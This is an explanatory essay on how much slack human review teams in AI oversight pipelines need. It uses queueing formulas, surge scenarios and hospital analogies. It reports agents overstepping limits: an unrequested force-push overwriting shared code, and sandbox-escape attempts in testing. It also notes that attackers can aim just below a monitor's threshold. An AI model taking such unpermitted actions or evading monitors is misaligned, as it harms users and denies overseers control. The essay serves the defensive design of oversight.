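# Should AI oversight pipelines keep slack capacity for sudden surges in review load?

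## What an AI oversight pipeline is and where its limits lie

An AI oversight pipeline is the chain of software and people that watches an AI system while it works. The first step is a monitor, a program that scores the system's activity and picks out what looks wrong. The monitor is often an AI model itself. Each case it sends to a person is called a flag. Human reviewers read the flags, and an incident team acts on the few that turn out to be serious. Companies use these pipelines to catch misuse of chatbots and, increasingly, to oversee AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out in many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser.

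These stages don't scale at the same speed. A company with enough computing power can double its monitoring in an afternoon, but doubling its trained reviewers takes longer. If a more capable model or an attack suddenly increases the load, human review is therefore likely to fall behind first. The question is whether the company should pay for extra review capacity that it will need only during such surges.

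The question makes sense only if human attention is limited, which much writing on AI safety has overlooked. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) opens with two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions go to a person. One sends its reviewer five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. The second looks safer only if we assume that the reviewer never tires and is always available. The paper therefore treats oversight as two simultaneous problems, telling risky actions from safe ones and allocating limited attention among them.

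### One flagged action, from monitor to incident team

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a coding agent at a software company is repairing a failing test. Its change conflicts with a colleague's, and without being asked, the agent tries to "force-push" to the main branch, which means overwriting the team's shared copy of the code with its own version. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists force-pushing among the security-sensitive things that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did on very rare occasions.

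The monitor reads the command and the work that led up to it, then gives the command a risk score. If the score exceeds the flagging threshold, the case goes to the next stage. A monitor that has to finish before the command runs has roughly seconds to work, while one that reads logs afterwards can take minutes or hours.

Software also does the next step, a first check that discards familiar false alarms. In the pipeline Anthropic described in February, a smaller model did this check, and a separate tool then summarized what was left so that a researcher could start from the summary instead of the full log of a long task.

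Then a person opens the flag, looks at what the user asked for and what the agent did, and decides whether the action was harmless. Suppose this takes half an hour. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back what it has done. Without that authority, a reviewer can approve actions but cannot really intervene.

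Our reviewer decides that the force-push was harmful and hands it to the incident team, which restores the lost code and checks whether other agents have done the same. Anthropic described a similar response in its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview. The company would undo the consequences, look for similar actions and undo those too, patch security or the monitors in the short term, and change how it trains its models in the medium term. Undoing the consequences may take hours, while changing the training may take months. Staff decide case by case how much effort to spend on an incident.

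A case from April 2026 illustrates the delays. Contractors at data-labeling firms obtained a key to several of Anthropic's models. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document. By then the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. People were responsible rather than an AI agent, so the case applies only loosely here. Still, nearly all of the exposure came before anyone at the company knew, and a backlog of unread flags lengthens that period.

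A pipeline is only one part of oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, about how they supervise coding agents. Besides watching agents work and reviewing the results, the developers set limits before the agent started and planned the task with it. Those earlier steps also affect review load. For example, reviewers have no force-pushes to check if the agent isn't permitted to make them.

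### The basic quantities

Suppose the company's agents take 6,000 actions an hour, the monitor and the first check together pass one in a thousand to a person, and four reviewers are on duty.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | Flags that reach reviewers per hour | 6 |
| Review time | Reviewer time that one flag takes | 30 minutes |
| Capacity | Flags the team can properly review per hour | 8 |
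| Utilization | Arrival rate divided by capacity | 6/8, or 75% |
| Backlog | Flags that have arrived and still await review | 4, after one hour that brings 12 |
| Slack | Capacity kept on purpose above the average load | 2 flags an hour, the work of one reviewer |

If *n* reviewers each need *s* hours per flag and flags arrive at a rate of λ per hour, capacity is *n*/*s* flags per hour and utilization is λ*s*/*n*. Utilization rises with both λ and *s*, so review load can surge even if the number of flags doesn't. If a new model's actions take an hour to understand instead of half an hour, utilization in the example goes from 75% to 150%.

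The definition of capacity includes only flags that are reviewed properly. Four people could close thirty flags an hour by glancing at each one, but that would not be useful review.

At 75% utilization, one reviewer in four is idle on average. But flags come in bunches, so waits lengthen steeply as utilization nears 100%, and above 100% the backlog grows for as long as the load lasts.

Most of what the reviewers read will be harmless. Suppose that one action in 100,000 does real damage. At 6,000 actions an hour, that is one damaging action about every 17 hours, and in that time the reviewers receive about 100 flags. Even if the monitor never misses, 99 of the 100 are false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that a monitor's threshold cannot be set on accuracy alone, because even a very low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the reviewers when nearly everything an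 agent does is benign. The threshold must also reflect how many flags people can handle. Load also grows with the volume of work, so if the company doubles its agents, the flags double even though no agent behaves worse.

### Holding the action or letting it pass

The company sets a rule beforehand for what happens to the force-push while it waits for a reviewer. Under "hold until reviewed", the command does not run until a person has decided. Under "pass and review later", it runs at once and a person examines it afterwards.

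OpenAI chose the first rule for an internal model that works on its own for very long periods. The company had paused access to the model after it behaved in unwanted ways, then restored limited access with new safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one of these safeguards, a monitor that follows the whole session, can pause it, and alerts the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, applies a similar rule to single commands. Anthropic reported that commands outside a user's approved list usually wait for that user's consent. In both cases the reviewer is the person who gave the agent its task, so the waiting is spread over many small queues, whereas everything held for a central review team waits in one. The system then needs to keep track of what it has stopped, which is why *Engineering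 Reliable Coding Agents* recommends tying every flag to the particular state it pauses.

A stricter variant ends the task, so no agent waits for a verdict. After several incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic deployed a classifier (a model that sorts activity into categories) in its testing environments. When the classifier detects an attempt to break out of the environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Each false alarm loses a run, which may matter little in a test but a lot in the middle of a customer's project.

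The two companies' pipelines for their own staff's coding agents mainly follow the second rule, which is to let actions pass and review them later. False alarms are so common that holding every flagged action would stop a lot of good work. But later review helps only where someone can still repair the damage, and Anthropic says outright that it is an unsuitable safeguard against unrecoverable actions. Nobody can take back a password that an agent has posted on the public internet, for example. The force-push is an intermediate case, because colleagues can usually restore the code from another copy.

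A backlog causes different losses under the two rules. Suppose twelve flags pile up in the example, and the last one waits about an hour and a half. If the company holds flagged actions, twelve agents sit idle, and whoever needs their work has to wait. Users will complain, and managers will soon hear of the backlog. If the company lets flagged actions pass, everything seems to run normally. But if one of the twelve is the force-push, the rest of the team spends that hour and a half building on the wrong code, and the agent may meanwhile do the same in another project.

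Holding agents for review also slows the arrival of new flags, because an agent on hold takes no actions. If 12 of the company's 100 agents are waiting, the arrival rate falls by roughly 12%, and it keeps falling as more agents stop. This slows the growth of the backlog, but only because the agents are doing less work. Under pass and review later, agents keep producing flags at the full rate however far behind the reviewers are.

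### Two real pipelines by volume

In March 2026 OpenAI described the monitor it runs over its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories over five months. A trajectory is the full record of what an agent saw and did during a task. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the monitor, and none outside such tests reached the highest level. The moderate alerts went to two teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents. OpenAI says the monitor finishes its own review and passes the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes, which doesn't include the time those people spend reading them.

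A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week. "Tens of millions" of trajectories means at least ten million, so people saw no more than one in 10,000.

Anthropic's researchers also read in full only a small share of what its monitors flag. Anthropic reported that in February 2026 its monitor produced around 10,000 positives a week. Software filtered and summarized these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 positives. Anthropic reported that by April it had expanded to two monitors and researchers were reading about 50 trajectories a week. For one of the monitors, the second stage alone removed 95% of what the first stage had flagged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* again puts manual review at about 50 trajectories a week.

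Two of the largest AI developers each send about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. At half an hour per case, that is 25 hours of reading a week, less than one full-time job. Real cases may well take longer, since some agents work for a day at a time, and the reviewers at Anthropic are specialists who also have their own research to do. Even so, doubling human capacity at this stage would apparently take only a few more people.

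Anthropic's software picks out the most concerning cases for its researchers, so the figure of 50 probably reflects how much they can read at least as much as how much suspicious behavior there is. In a week with twice as many bad cases, they could still read only 50. The software would leave out the rest, and no count would show a backlog.

### The question and the main answers to it

Human review has already become the bottleneck at least once, in training rather than deployment. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing practice environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn by trial and error, faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each environment that the automatic checks flagged, and faulty ones began to arrive faster than the company could filter or fix them. Anthropic says that in April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month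 and rebuilt the review process. The freeze in effect stopped new work from reaching the reviewers until they could catch up.

Reid and colleagues recommend that an organization set a maximum load for each reviewer and, when it is exceeded, slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They would also leave low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. Their advice briefly covers all four main ways to handle surges.

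- **Keep spare reviewers.** A surge arrives faster than a company can hire and train, so only people who are already on duty or on call can absorb it.
- **Automate review.** Software grows with computing power, and Claude could review 9.2 million flagged transcripts when Anthropic searched its records for security incidents, a pile that would cost a human reader more than 70 working years at one minute each.
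- **Limit what the AI may do when reviewers are busy.** Hiring adds capacity in a straight line at best while the load can compound, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues about courts, patent offices and journals that face AI-written submissions, and a company has more control over its own agents than a court has over who files.
- **Accept delay.** Many surges end by themselves, and where an action is easy to undo, a late review costs less than a reviewer who sits idle for most of the year.

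## Sizing the review team for ordinary days

A review team needs slack even if no surge ever comes. If it has exactly enough reviewers for its average load, it falls behind, because flags arrive irregularly. Reviewers run out of work in quiet hours and can't save that idle time for the hours when they get more flags than they can handle.

Suppose a company's monitor sends people 40 flags an hour and each takes 12 minutes to review on average. That is enough work to keep eight reviewers busy all the time. If the flags arrive independently of one another, about one hour in eight will bring 48 or more. The company can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how long flags will wait with nine, ten or twelve people on duty.

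### From arrival rate to waiting time

Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects the backlog with the wait:

*L* = λ*W*

Little's law is *L* = λ*W*, where *L* is the average number of flags waiting, λ is the average arrival rate and *W* is the average time before a reviewer opens a flag. If ten flags are usually waiting and 40 arrive per hour, the average wait is 10/40 of an hour, or 15 minutes. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals and review times, as long as the queue doesn't keep growing. A manager can work out the average delay by counting waiting flags and hourly arrivals, without timing individual flags.

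Little's law doesn't predict how large the backlog will be for a given team. The Erlang C formula does, under stricter assumptions. Flags arrive at random at a steady average rate and wait in one line for the next free reviewer. Review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in many-server queueing systems*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

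*P* = *X* / (*X* + (1 − ρ)*Y*)

*X* = *a*ⁿ/*n*!

*Y* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)!

*P* is the probability that a new flag has to wait, and *n* is the number of reviewers. The load *a* equals λ*s*, where *s* is the mean review time in hours, so it is the number of reviewers that the work keeps busy on average. Utilization, ρ, is *a*/*n*. The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to that one. The mean wait is then

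*W* = *P* × *s*/(*n* − *a*)

With ten reviewers, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The load *a* is 40 × 0.2 = 8, and utilization is 8/10, or 80%.
2. *X* is 8¹⁰/10!, or about 295.9.
3. *Y*, the sum of the ten terms from 1 to 8⁹/9!, is about 2,136.2.
4. *P* is 295.9/(295.9 + 0.2 × 2,136.2), or about 0.41.
5. *W* is 0.41 × 12 minutes/(10 − 8), or about 2.5 minutes.

The same steps for other team sizes give this table, in which the backlog comes from Little's law.

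| Reviewers | Utilization | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Mean backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | – | no limit | no limit |
| 9 | 89% | 65% | 7.8 minutes | 5.2 flags |
| 10 | 80% | 41% | 2.5 minutes | 1.6 flags |
| 11 | 73% | 24% | 1.0 minute | 0.7 flags |
| 12 | 67% | 14% | 0.4 minutes | 0.3 flags |

The team needs a ninth reviewer. Adding a tenth cuts the average wait by more than five minutes per flag, while adding a twelfth cuts it by about half a minute. Some flags wait much longer than average. With nine reviewers, about one flag in 19 waits more than half an hour, compared with about one in 360 with ten.

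If the company holds flagged actions until they are reviewed, about five agents sit idle in the queue at any time with nine reviewers, and fewer than two with ten. If it lets the actions go ahead and reviews them later, an extra five minutes' delay before review seldom changes much, and nine reviewers may be enough for ordinary days.

### How waits grow near full utilization

Real flags don't follow Erlang's assumptions exactly. Kingman's approximation, also from 1961, replaces them with two measures of irregularity. For a single reviewer it is

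*W* ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²)/2 × *s*

The symbol *c*ₐ² is the variance of the time between arrivals divided by the square of its mean, and *c*ₛ² is the same ratio for review times. Both equal 1 under Erlang's assumptions. If flags arrive at even intervals and all take the same time to review, both are 0 and no flag waits.

The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) makes waits rise steeply near full utilization. With 12-minute reviews and both ratios at 1, a flag waits 12 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half the time. The average wait is 48 minutes at 80% utilization, nearly two hours at 90%, and about 20 hours at 99%. Raising utilization from 80% to 90% gets an eighth more work from the reviewer but more than doubles the wait.

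Flags from AI agents probably come in bursts, for instance when many copies of an agent run into the same broken tool. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) point out in *Queue & AI* that bursty arrivals lengthen waits just as irregular task times do. Engineers often extend Kingman's correction to larger teams by multiplying the Erlang C wait by (*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²)/2. With burstier arrivals, where *c*ₐ² is 4 instead of 1, the wait with ten reviewers rises from 2.5 minutes to about six. A company should measure *c*ₐ² from the timestamps of its flags before trusting the table above.

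Both formulas also describe long-run averages at a constant arrival rate. *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* (Green, Kolesar and Whitt, 2006) shows how to adapt such models when demand follows a predictable daily pattern. For a review team, the simplest version is to calculate staffing separately for each part of the day. Staffing based on a 24-hour average would provide too few people for a busy afternoon and too many for a quiet night. The formulas also take review time as given, although people under pressure may check less carefully.

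### Why a large team needs proportionally less slack

Suppose each of the ten reviewers has a separate queue that receives four flags an hour. Each reviewer is still busy 80% of the time, but the mean wait is 48 minutes, compared with 2.5 minutes for a shared queue. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain that with separate queues, one reviewer can sit idle while flags pile up for another, which cannot happen when they share a queue.

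Combining teams can shorten waits with fewer reviewers. If four product groups each get 10 flags an hour and employ three reviewers, the mean wait is 5.3 minutes. A single team of ten reviewers with one queue would have a shorter mean wait than those twelve working in separate groups.

Pooling works because random variation grows more slowly than the load. *Reducing the length of postnatal hospital stay* gives an example from maternity care. A ward that admits 20 patients a day will very rarely have to admit 30, while a ward that admits six will often have to admit nine or more. Both figures are 50% above the ward's average. If admissions are independent, the large ward reaches that level about once in seven weeks and the small one about once a week.

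The square-root staffing rule turns this into a number:

*n* = *a* + β√*a*

The first term covers the average load and the second is the slack. The slack term contains a square root because independent arrivals follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the typical fluctuation around a load *a* is √*a*. The company chooses β based on how much waiting it accepts. *Capacity sizing under parameter uncertainty* traces the idea to work by Erlang in 1917.

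Ten reviewers for a load of eight correspond to a β of about 0.71. If the load grows a hundredfold, to 800, the same β gives 820 reviewers, so the slack falls from 25% of the load to 2.5%. Halfin and Whitt (1981), in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*, worked out what happens to waiting as teams grow in this way. The chance that a flag has to wait settles at

1 / (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β))

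where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the area under it up to β. For a β of 0.71 this is 37%, not far from the exact 41% for ten reviewers. Other rules don't keep the balance. If the company always has two spare reviewers, nearly every flag waits once the team is large. If it always has 25% spare, almost no flag waits but 160 of the 800-load team's 1,000 reviewers could go without much loss.

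The square-root rule, however, covers only random variation, in which flags arrive independently. A new model can raise the number of flags everywhere at once, and then pooling doesn't help. A 3% rise is enough to overload the team of 820, while the team of ten can absorb almost 25%. So the more closely a large team's staffing fits ordinary days, the more it needs a separate reserve for surges.

Very small teams have the opposite problem. Suppose the 50 or so weekly cases at Anthropic or OpenAI take half an hour each, arrive at random during a 40-hour week, and one reviewer handles them in order. That person would be busy 63% of the time and a case would wait 50 minutes on average. A second reviewer would cut the wait to about three minutes, but each reviewer would be idle more than two thirds of the time. It makes sense for these reviewers to have other work they can interrupt.

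Merging teams saves less if their members can't replace one another. A reviewer who knows network intrusions may be of little use for a flag about biology. Even where merging is possible, the gains can be moderate. *Using stochastic simulation modelling to study occupancy levels of decentralised admission avoidance* (Kakad, Utley and Dahl, 2023) found in simulations that merging small Norwegian care units could reduce the number of beds by up to 20%.

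### A check against hospital beds

Hospital planners have argued for decades about the same trade-off with beds. Much of the argument goes back to a 1999 *BMJ* paper by Bagust, Place and Posnett that simulated emergency admissions to a hypothetical 200-bed English hospital. The risk of running out of beds became noticeable when average occupancy exceeded about 85%, and at 90% or more the hospital could expect regular shortages and periodic crises. According to Keegan's *Hospital bed occupancy* (2010), the hospital would be short of beds on four days a year at 85% occupancy.

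The theory gives a very similar answer. At 85% occupancy, 170 of the 200 beds are in use on average. If the number of patients who need a bed follows a Poisson distribution, it exceeds 200 on about 1.1% of days, or four days a year. This rises to 24 days at 90% occupancy and 81 at 95%. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation is much cruder than the simulation, but both show the same steep rise. There is also some evidence from real hospitals. Keegan reports that among the 20 largest general public hospitals with emergency departments in New South Wales, those with higher bed occupancy tended to do worse at admitting emergency patients (a correlation of −0.48).

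The 85% figure then became a rule of thumb for hospitals of all sizes. Bain, Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *Myths of ideal hospital occupancy*, object that it applies only to the simulated system. Occupancy and shortages both result from the number of beds, arrivals and lengths of stay, so no single occupancy is safe for every hospital.

The 85% rule can be far off, as the Strategy Unit (2024) found when it modelled a children's ward in Greater Manchester. With 34 beds, the ward is 54% full on average and has a 0.1% chance of all beds being full. With 22 beds, it averages the supposedly safe 85%, and that chance rises to 34%. Pratt and Wood (2021), in *Addressing overestimation and insensitivity in the 85% target for average bed occupancy*, simulated wards using real length-of-stay data from England. The right average occupancy was 45–79% for a ward with 15 beds and 64–84% for one with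 50, depending on the circumstances. They concluded that 85% is too high in the vast majority of settings.

Most AI review teams are closer in size to the small ward than to the 200-bed hospital, so a manager who applies the 85% rule to a team of ten would probably understaff it. It is better to decide how long a flag may wait, calculate how many reviewers that takes, and accept the resulting utilization.

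### The flagging threshold sets the load

Hospital planners sometimes choose an occupancy target to fit the beds they already have. *Planning beds bed occupancy and risk* (2019), a paper from Gooroo, a company that sells planning software, describes a typical conversation. At 85% occupancy the plan requires more beds than the hospital has, so the planners try 90%, then 95%, until the numbers fit.

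An AI company has an even easier way out. A hospital can't do much about how many people break a leg, but an AI company can reduce its review load by raising the monitor's threshold. Suppose the company in the example has only eight reviewers, who can't keep up with 40 flags an hour. If the company raises the threshold until only 32 arrive, utilization falls to 80% and the mean wait to 3.4 minutes. The queue now looks healthy, but eight cases an hour no longer reach a reviewer. Most are probably false alarms, but the company can't tell from its waiting times whether all of them are.

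*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats this kind of adjustment as normal. In its setup, a monitor scores an agent's behavior from 1 to 10, and the company sets the audit threshold to catch as much misuse as it can without producing more false alarms than people can review. The benchmark caps false alarms at 10% of harmless runs, which is useful for comparing monitors but far too high for most deployments. At 4,000 harmless runs an hour, that cap would allow up to 400 false alarms, enough to keep 80 reviewers busy at 12 minutes each. To stay at 40 flags an hour, the company would have to choose a threshold that flags at most 1% of harmless runs.

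Setting the threshold so that the team can keep up is reasonable, since a flag is useless if nobody has time to read it. But the company then can't use a short queue as evidence that it has enough reviewers. It needs to find out what it misses, most obviously by reviewing a small random sample of cases from below the threshold. In the example, reviewing two of these cases an hour would add 5% to the load. Sampling also hinders attackers. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that adversaries who learn where scrutiny stops can aim just below that point, and suggest making inspections partly random.

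### When AI help lengthens the queue

The company could also try to shorten each review, for example by having an AI summarize the case and recommend a decision for the reviewer to check. Bartolucci and Vivo's model shows why this can lengthen the queue even if it reduces the average time per case. The reviewer misses some of the AI's errors, and a missed error may return as a complaint or an incident that takes the same team hours to sort out.

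In the model, an AI-assisted case takes *r* + *MR* hours of human time. The checking time is *r*, *M* is 1 if an error gets through and 0 if not, and *R* is the time for the rework. Most cases take only *r*, while a few take much longer. By Kingman's formula with random arrivals, the mean wait is proportional to τ²(1 + *c*²)/(1 − ρ), where τ is the mean human time per case including rework, *c*² is its irregularity as defined above and ρ is utilization. With *A* for AI-assisted work and *H* for work by hand, AI help shortens the wait only if

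(1 + *c*_A²)/(1 + *c*_H²) < (τ_H/τ_A)² × (1 − ρ_A)/(1 − ρ_H)

The left side measures how much less predictable the work becomes. It has to be smaller than the square of the saving in average time multiplied by the relative increase in the team's free capacity.

In their main example, a case takes an hour by hand, with little variation (*c*_H² = 0.10). With AI help, the check takes half an hour, but 15% of cases come back, so the average time is 0.85 hours and the variation measure rises to 1.25. These figures imply that a returned case takes nearly three hours in total. If the team would be busy half the time working by hand, AI help lengthens the mean wait from 33 to about 42 minutes. If it would be busy 90% of the time, AI help shortens the mean wait from almost five hours to about three. The waits are equal when the team would be busy 76% of the time by hand.

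So AI helps teams with little slack the most, and it can slow down teams that have plenty. It can let an overloaded team keep up, but only if enough cases go through the AI and checking plus expected rework takes less time than doing the case by hand. In the example, a team whose load is 10% over capacity would have to send at least 61% of its cases through the AI. If the load is more than about 18% over capacity, even sending all of them would not be enough.

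The example's numbers are illustrative, and the model treats the whole team as a single server. It also assumes that missed errors return to the team, but in AI oversight many may not. If a reviewer wrongly clears an agent that has copied customer data, the harm may surface in another department months later, or never. The review team's figures would then show faster work and shorter queues, and AI help would look better than it is. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore want organizations to follow cases after the decision and count all the human time they take. They expect the irregularity of AI-assisted work to be the hardest quantity to estimate, because it depends on rare, very long cases that a few weeks of records may not contain.

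## What a surge does to the queue

The waits calculated so far arise because flags sometimes bunch up by chance. The queue grows for a while, then the team catches up because its capacity exceeds the average arrival rate. In a surge, the average arrival rate exceeds capacity, either because more flags arrive or because capacity falls. The backlog then keeps growing until capacity at least matches the arrival rate again.

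### Four causes of overload

A team can fall behind if more flags arrive, if fewer reviewers are on duty, if each review takes longer, or if the monitor becomes less reliable. The ten reviewers in the example get 40 flags an hour and can review 50. They would fall behind if three of them were absent, or if the average review took 16 minutes instead of 12. If the 40 flags are false alarms from 4,000 harmless runs an hour, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.3% would also put them behind.

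Pipelines that send people very few cases are especially sensitive to small increases in the monitor's wrong escalations. OpenAI's monitor sends people no more than one trajectory in 10,000, so if it wrongly escalated one more in every 10,000, the human review load would at least double.

Reviewers also depend on software to discard false alarms before they see them. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar dependence in computer systems. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database gets ten times as many requests as it can answer. By the same arithmetic, if Anthropic lost the second stage that removes 95% of one monitor's flags, twenty times as many flags would come through.

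A monitor can also get worse without sending more flags, by giving dangerous actions low scores. The queue then looks normal or unusually short. The review load rises only when the company notices the problem and lowers the flagging threshold to catch those actions.

An attack campaign mainly adds more flags to the queue. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models on its answers. If a person spent 12 minutes on each account, ten reviewers would need twelve full working weeks. In practice a company would judge linked accounts in groups, but the attackers make this harder. According to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*, they replaced banned accounts with new ones, so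 flags recur, and mixed their traffic with ordinary customers' requests, so each flag takes longer to judge.

A jump in capability probably affects review time most, since a more capable agent works for longer and does things reviewers haven't seen before. The monitor can also become less reliable, because its developers tuned it on an older model's behavior. And people will give a better agent more work.

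| Cause | Attack campaign | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|
| More flags | Main effect | Likely, as use grows |
| Fewer reviewers | Possible, if some join the incident team | Possible, if only some can judge the new model's work |
| Longer reviews | Likely, if attackers imitate ordinary users | Main effect |
| Less reliable monitor | Possible, if attackers learn to evade it | Likely, until developers retune it |

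Unlike most attacks, a capability jump doesn't recede. The two can also coincide. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* reports that the largest of the three campaigns switched to new versions of Claude within 24 hours. A company that releases a model should therefore expect some attackers on the first day, when its reviewers know the model least.

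### A surge that ends

Suppose flags normally arrive at a rate of λ₀ per hour, and at a higher rate λ₁ during a surge that lasts *D* hours. If the team can review *C* flags an hour, the backlog at the end of the surge is

*B* = (λ₁ − *C*) × *D*

After the surge, the team can use only its slack to work off the backlog, because new flags keep arriving at the normal rate. The clearing time is

*T* = *B*/(*C* − λ₀)

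In the example, suppose the arrival rate doubles from 40 to 80 flags an hour for eight hours and then returns to normal. Each reviewer handles five flags an hour, and the team takes the oldest flag first.

| Reviewers | Capacity per hour | Backlog after 8 hours | Wait for a flag that arrives at the end | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 280 flags | 6.2 hours | 56 hours |
| 10 | 50 | 240 flags | 4.8 hours | 24 hours |
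| 12 | 60 | 160 flags | 2.7 hours | 8 hours |

None of these teams comes close to keeping up with the surge. Going from nine reviewers to twelve cuts the backlog by less than half, but it cuts the time needed to clear it by a factor of seven, because the larger team has four times as much slack and a smaller backlog. On an ordinary day, the three extra reviewers would shorten the average wait by about seven minutes.

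Recovery takes 56 hours if nine people are on duty around the clock. If agents and reviewers all work eight hours a day, the team needs seven working days to recover from one bad day.

If the load doubles for a time *D*, the backlog takes *D* × (1 − σ)/σ to clear after the surge ends, where σ is slack as a share of the normal load. With 25% slack, clearing it takes three times as long as the surge, and with 50% it takes equally long. If the load rises to *k* times normal, *D* is instead multiplied by (*k* − 1 − σ)/σ, so after a tripling the team of ten would need 56 hours and the team of twelve would need 24.

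Over the surge and recovery, flags spend a total of 8,960 hours in the queue with nine reviewers and 1,280 hours with twelve. This total is roughly the agent time the company loses if it holds flagged actions. If it lets them pass, the total is the time in which harmful actions can go unnoticed.

A slow recovery also leaves the team exposed to the next surge. Suppose a second eight-hour doubling begins 24 hours after the first one ends. The team of ten has just cleared its backlog, so it ends up with 240 flags again. The team of nine still has 160 flags left, and its backlog grows to 440.

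These formulas use averages, and chance matters more for a team with little slack. If arrivals and review times vary as the Erlang C formula assumes, a manager with nine reviewers can't predict with much confidence when the queue will be back to normal, because the clearing time has a standard deviation of about 14 hours. With twelve reviewers, the standard deviation is less than an hour and a half.

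The same formulas work for the other causes. Suppose the arrival rate stays at 40, but four reviewers are away for eight hours. The team of ten falls behind by 80 flags and needs eight hours to recover. The team of nine falls behind by 120 and needs 24 hours. The team of twelve just keeps up.

If reviews take longer, a count of waiting flags understates the backlog. Suppose 40 flags an hour still arrive, but for eight hours each new flag needs 24 minutes of review instead of 12. Ten reviewers can then handle only 25 an hour, and the backlog reaches 120 flags, half as many as when arrivals doubled. But each of those flags takes twice as long to review, so both backlogs contain 48 hours of work and take 24 hours to clear. A company that expects a more capable model should therefore measure its backlog in reviewer hours.

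### A rise that lasts

If the arrival rate goes to 80 and stays there, none of the three teams ever recovers. Slack only determines how long the company has before the delay becomes unacceptable. After *t* hours, a new flag faces a wait of

(λ₁ − *C*) × *t*/*C*

The acceptable wait depends on what the agents do. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats human review as ineffective once the expected wait exceeds the time in which someone can still reverse the action. If this limit is four hours, the wait reaches it after 5.1 hours with nine reviewers, 6.7 hours with ten and 12 hours with twelve.

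In that time, someone has to find out what is happening and bring the load below capacity. The obvious first step is to read a sample of the new flags to see whether they are mostly false alarms, repeats of one incident, or real problems. Judging whether the rise will last is harder, because the temporary surge and the lasting rise look the same in the queue for the first eight hours. The team of ten reaches the four-hour limit before the temporary surge would have ended, so it has to act without knowing which one it faces, while the team of twelve can wait to find out.

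If on-call reviewers also need three hours to start work, the company has to call them within 3.7 hours if it has ten reviewers, and within nine hours if it has twelve. Sixteen reviewers can handle 80 flags an hour, but that only stops the backlog from growing. If six more people join the ten when the wait reaches four hours, the wait for new flags drops to two and a half hours and stays there. By the square-root rule, the company needs about 19 reviewers to restore ordinary service, and they would take 13 hours to clear the backlog.

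Few companies can find nine trained reviewers in half a day. It is quicker to repair the monitor or to slow and pause agents, as Reid and colleagues recommend. A pause can hold the load down while the company hires and trains reviewers, which may take months.

Load can also rise gradually. *Flow-by-Flow* shows that if load grows by a fixed percentage *g* each year and capacity stays the same, a team whose capacity is *m* times its starting load falls behind after ln(*m*)/ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30% growth, ten reviewers last about ten months in the example and twelve last about a year and a half. Doubling a team's capacity adds only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would nearly double either team's remaining time. An AI company can limit growth in load from its own agents more easily than from its outside users.

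### How a backlog feeds itself

Waiting flags can create more work, which the formulas leave out. A user who gets no answer may report the same problem again. An agent whose command is on hold may try a different one, which the monitor also flags. If the company lets flagged actions proceed while they await review, an agent may repeat its mistake elsewhere before anyone stops it. Hurried reviewers may also clear cases that later come back as rework, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

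The UK tax authority, HMRC, has the same problem with telephone calls. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) reports HMRC's estimate that 72% of the calls it received in 2023–24 were "failure demand", meaning calls caused by its own errors and delays, by customers chasing progress, or by customers' mistakes. At least 13% of calls were about progress. HMRC closed or restricted four helplines to deal with its backlogs, and shutting one of them for three months freed 350 staff. Delay explains only part of the 72%, but a slow office could spend much of its time answering calls about delays.

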